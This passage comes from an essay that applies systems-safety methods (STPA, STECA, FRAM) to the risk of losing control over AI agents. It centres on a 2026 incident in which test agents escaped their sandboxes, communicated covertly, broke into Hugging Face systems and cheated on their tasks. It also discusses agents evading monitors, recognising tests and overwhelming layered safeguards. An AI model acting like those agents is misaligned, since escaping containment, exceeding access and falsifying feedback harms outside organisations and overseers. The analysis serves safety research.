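- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
- pausing or restricting a model, or falling back on a weaker trusted one, if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for an imminent threat, within 24 hours.

The documents don't specify any feedback for the first three either. Whoever is responsible for pausing a model needs to learn that something is wrong with it, and the public record does not show how they would find out.

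Under the documents, a senior safety officer may also authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but nobody is named who can withdraw that permission once the model is in use. This largely overlaps with the third gap in the list. The officer can still restrict deployment when making decisions about scaling, so the gap only concerns models already in use.

The analysis includes the caveat that a company may well have people who do all these things without saying so in public. STECA's results therefore concern what outsiders can verify. Outside verification matters most for the risk assessments and incident reports, because the law requires both. The total of 50 gaps deserves less weight, since another analyst might divide them differently.

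### What fits into thirty minutes?

Some of the gaps concern speed. In one monitoring arrangement that the analysis draws on, a person reviews flagged activity about 30 minutes after the agent finishes an interaction. An agent that took one action every ten seconds, such as opening a file or running a command, would take 180 actions in those 30 minutes, and a hundred such agents would take 18,000.

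That rate is plausible. After agents entered its systems in July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That averages about 177 events every half hour over 48 hours, although many agents contributed to the total.

The delay can also be longer than 30 minutes, because the 30 minutes start only when the interaction ends. If an agent works for four hours without a break, no person looks at its first action until four and a half hours after the agent took it.

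One hazard in the STPA part of the analysis is that the agent works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. If this happens, the system must slow the agent down or hold its outputs until oversight catches up. Holding outputs can cause long delays. At one action every ten seconds, an agent takes 360 actions in an hour of work. If 1% of them have to wait 30 minutes each for a person, that adds 108 minutes, so an hour's work takes nearly three hours. If only one action in a thousand has to wait, the delay is about 11 minutes. Engineers therefore need to identify the few actions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, and hold those.

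People can review only a small part of what agents do. One company reports reviewing roughly 30 summaries a week, after automated filters have removed most of the alerts. If the same few people reviewed faster, they would still depend on those filters, and the analysis lists this dependence as a separate hazard.

A late shutdown command is one of the unsafe control actions in the STPA table. The command may be late because the alert sat in a queue, or because the company took too long to decide after the alert arrived. A language model helped generate about 250 such scenarios, and a second instance of the model sorted them into 35 types. People checked the results, but using a language model may still have influenced which scenarios the analysis includes.

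### How working safeguards wear down

The third method was Hollnagel's FRAM, which looks at how ordinary variation in people's and machines' work combines. The analysis modelled four activities: developers give the agent a task, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and monitors look for suspicious behaviour. Company policies shape all four. FRAM added four ways in which safeguards can weaken without any of them breaking down:

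- **Safeguards drift together.** Exceptions to the access rules accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers receive more code than before.
- **A new model arrives.** The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitors are still set up for the old one.
- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** Its code, tests and documentation fill the codebase, and people judge later work against them.
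- **The explanation comes with the code.** Reviewers read the agent's account of what the code does, then tend to confirm that account instead of examining the code independently.

The first pattern is Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary, applied to several safeguards under the same pressure. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes. If they err independently, one dangerous change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check weakens until it misses 20%, eight in 1,000 get through. Doubling each check's miss rate therefore lets through eight times as many dangerous changes.

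The STPA part of the analysis described a reviewer who trusts the agent too much. The FRAM part added an explanation of how a careful reviewer in a sound control structure develops that trust over months. It also showed that the monitor's warning may arrive after reviewers have already accepted the code.

The analysis has weak evidence because FRAM depends on watching people work, and the only sources available were documents about how companies intend the work to happen. The analysis dropped two further patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem. The remaining four are plausible but unconfirmed, and the analysis does not rank them because it lacks operational data.

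It recommends that companies measure, for example, the time from alert to intervention and the number and age of exceptions to the access rules. They could publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor. These measurements would at least show whether the drift is real.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in closed environments and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left these environments, communicated although the company had not enabled them to, and broke into outside systems. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity.

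Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI reports in its technical account that its own customers' data was not affected. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour separately and published their own report.

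OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance does not reach the leaders who handle the July response |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to a test run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
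| 4–5 July | A shared internal service fails, and responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, blocks the routes it knows about, and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents, without knowing whose | OpenAI makes the connection on 20 July |
| 19 July | A security alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates and begins to stop the test runs |

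Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signs from May and June as warnings that the company missed or did not act on. A control analysis would distinguish between the two cases. More monitoring would not have helped in either, because in May the observation existed but did not reach the people who needed it, and in June responders knew that agents were exchanging messages but let the run continue.

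Feedback was missing later, while the agents were inside Hugging Face. The intrusion began on 11 July and OpenAI's alert came eight days later, on the 19th, compared with the 30-minute delay in the June analysis. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour, but they were not running in these tests. The separate test environments also shared an internal service, although the agents in them were supposed to work alone. One lesson in the technical report is that security controls must be independent of one another, as the tank with two shut-off channels also showed.

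The tests gave the agents no acceptable way to stop. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may have had no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the intrusion. Telling the agents to report when a task could not be solved, and giving them credit for doing so honestly, would have been a control on the pressure to keep going.

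### Did the analyses anticipate this?

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* appeared in June 2026, a few weeks before the intrusion. Its scenarios include late feedback, staff who assume someone else is handling a problem, and an agent that finds a way around a restriction. It also notes, based on the companies' own reports, that agents might discover unmonitored channels.

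These matches are real, but they are weak evidence of foresight because a scenario such as "feedback is missing or delayed" fits almost any accident. The analyses' omissions are more informative.

That analysis and Mylius's each list six losses, all of them to the AI company. Damage to Hugging Face would count only through its effect on OpenAI's reputation, finances or legal position. Mylius says that a full analysis might include other people's losses, and the June analysis deliberately leaves harm to society for a higher level of control. But an analyst who started with the loss "agents damage another organisation's systems" would have had to ask how that organisation could warn the AI company and whom it should call.

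The setting was different too. Mylius excluded testing before deployment, as did Barrett and colleagues, and the June analysis concentrated on agents doing useful work for developers. The danger in July arose in tests for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Barrett and colleagues had also excluded groups of agents, but in July the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. These exclusions were choices about scope. STPA can handle a test environment as readily as a metro train, but a hazard analysis can help prevent accidents only in the situations the analyst includes.

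As at Moerdijk, it is also necessary to ask which missing control would have changed the outcome. Stopping the run on 27 June would have ended it two weeks before the intrusion, but other runs could have followed the same path. OpenAI did intervene more forcefully on 5 July, yet agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after testing resumed. A stronger constraint would have been:

> After agents leave a closed environment, tests must not resume until responders have established how the agents got out and an independent team has confirmed that the environment is closed.

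Such a rule might have delayed the tests for weeks. It would also have required someone with the authority to keep them closed, and the STECA analysis found no such role in the public documents.

### A process that acts on its controller

Leveson built STAMP mostly on examples in which the controlled process may be complicated but does not study the controller or try to influence what the controller sees. Ice on the rails, for example, does not react to a train's speed sensors. An AI agent can study its controller and influence what the controller sees. If it shapes the feedback people use to judge it, it may make the control loop look healthy whether or not it is.

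FRAM explicitly assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best under imperfect conditions. According to the June analysis, this assumption fails if an agent adapts its behaviour to avoid monitoring.

The problem also affects the evidence from tests. Trials without a dangerous event put an upper limit on the event's likely rate only if the program behaves the same way in use as in the trials. If an agent can recognise a test and behave differently during it, even three million clean trials are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

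An agent can act on its controller without malice. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that its agents were trying to pass the test. Most already had the correct answer to their task but had obtained it by cheating. A test score is feedback to the company about what a model can do, and these answers would have made that feedback false.

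The agents then continued for days because their process model was wrong. Some had read public material about the test and concluded that the grader also checked how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so much of the attack could not have improved their scores. In STAMP's terms, the controlled process had a model of its controller and acted on it, a possibility Barrett and colleagues had raised.

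OpenAI later analysed training records and found that attempts to get around a task's limits had become more common during one training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them. The agents' behaviour affected the score, which then affected how later versions behaved. A diagram with one arrow for commands and another for feedback can include this loop, but only if the analyst draws training as well as use.

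Some of this behaviour is also closer to what Reason calls a violation than anything the Waymo cars did. One agent wrote that using a leaked credential against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to its goal. Another held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. What a model writes while working may not reliably explain its behaviour, but here the same record contains both the rule and the action that broke it.

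### Is it enough that STPA allows for intent?

Defenders of STPA can reply that it has never been limited to accidental causes. Control structures include people and companies with their own aims. Cruise gave regulators a false report about the dragging in San Francisco, and an analyst can diagram that the same way as a faulty sensor. The first three steps of STPA do not depend on why something happens, so a false report from an agent leads to the same unsafe control action whether the cause is a software bug or a deliberate choice.

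The June analysis supports this reply. Its scenarios include feedback falsified by its source, a shutdown that works only if the agent cooperates, and an agent that acts quickly when it detects that someone is about to stop it. Mylius's example of a persuaded auditor also involves an intentional cause. So the claim that STPA cannot represent such a system is wrong.

But representing an intentional cause is easier than dealing with it. The train primer's rule of stopping at an effective remedy works when wheels lock on ice and mislead the door controller, because ice does not adapt to the remedy, whereas an agent may look for another route. The routes that OpenAI blocked on 5 and 6 July were real weaknesses, but closing them did not contain the agents. A remedy against an agent therefore has to cover routes that the analyst has not thought of. Removing a connection to the outside does this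 better than filtering for known kinds of misuse.

Layered defences also protect less well against repeated attempts. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, so that both fail together once in 10,000. That may be good enough for a rare accidental event. But an agent that tries to get past them every ten seconds makes 10,000 attempts in about 28 hours. Even if it learns nothing from its failures, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63%. The chance is higher if it learns or shares what it finds with other agents.

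Feedback also needs to come from a source independent of the system. One constraint in the June analysis requires people to maintain the evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data independently of the system they are evaluating. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the intelligence agency has independent feedback because it learns about some plots from elsewhere. Hugging Face provided such feedback by accident in July, when it detected the intrusion in its own records.

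OpenAI is now investing more in monitoring its models' written reasoning. That reasoning helped the company reconstruct the incident, but OpenAI should not rely on it alone because the agent produces it. A second language model is only a partly independent check, since leading models tend to make the same mistakes, and a human auditor may be open to persuasion.

Engineers can test whether a safeguard resists an agent by having people or other models attack it. In Mylius's scenario, a team does this before deployment and there are staged attacks afterwards. STPA can show which safeguards to attack and who must respond if one fails, but its diagram can't show whether a safeguard will hold. A safeguard that withstood a less capable attacker may also fail against the agent.

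If no available safeguard is good enough, Barrett and colleagues suggest that a control model can still be useful, because it may show designers that they are planning something they could not control and should not build. The four conditions for control can be used to test this. For example, a company that can observe an agent only through information the agent could have altered does not meet the condition of being able to observe the process. The remaining control action is to limit the agent or not run it, and the company has to be willing to do so. After the July intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs.
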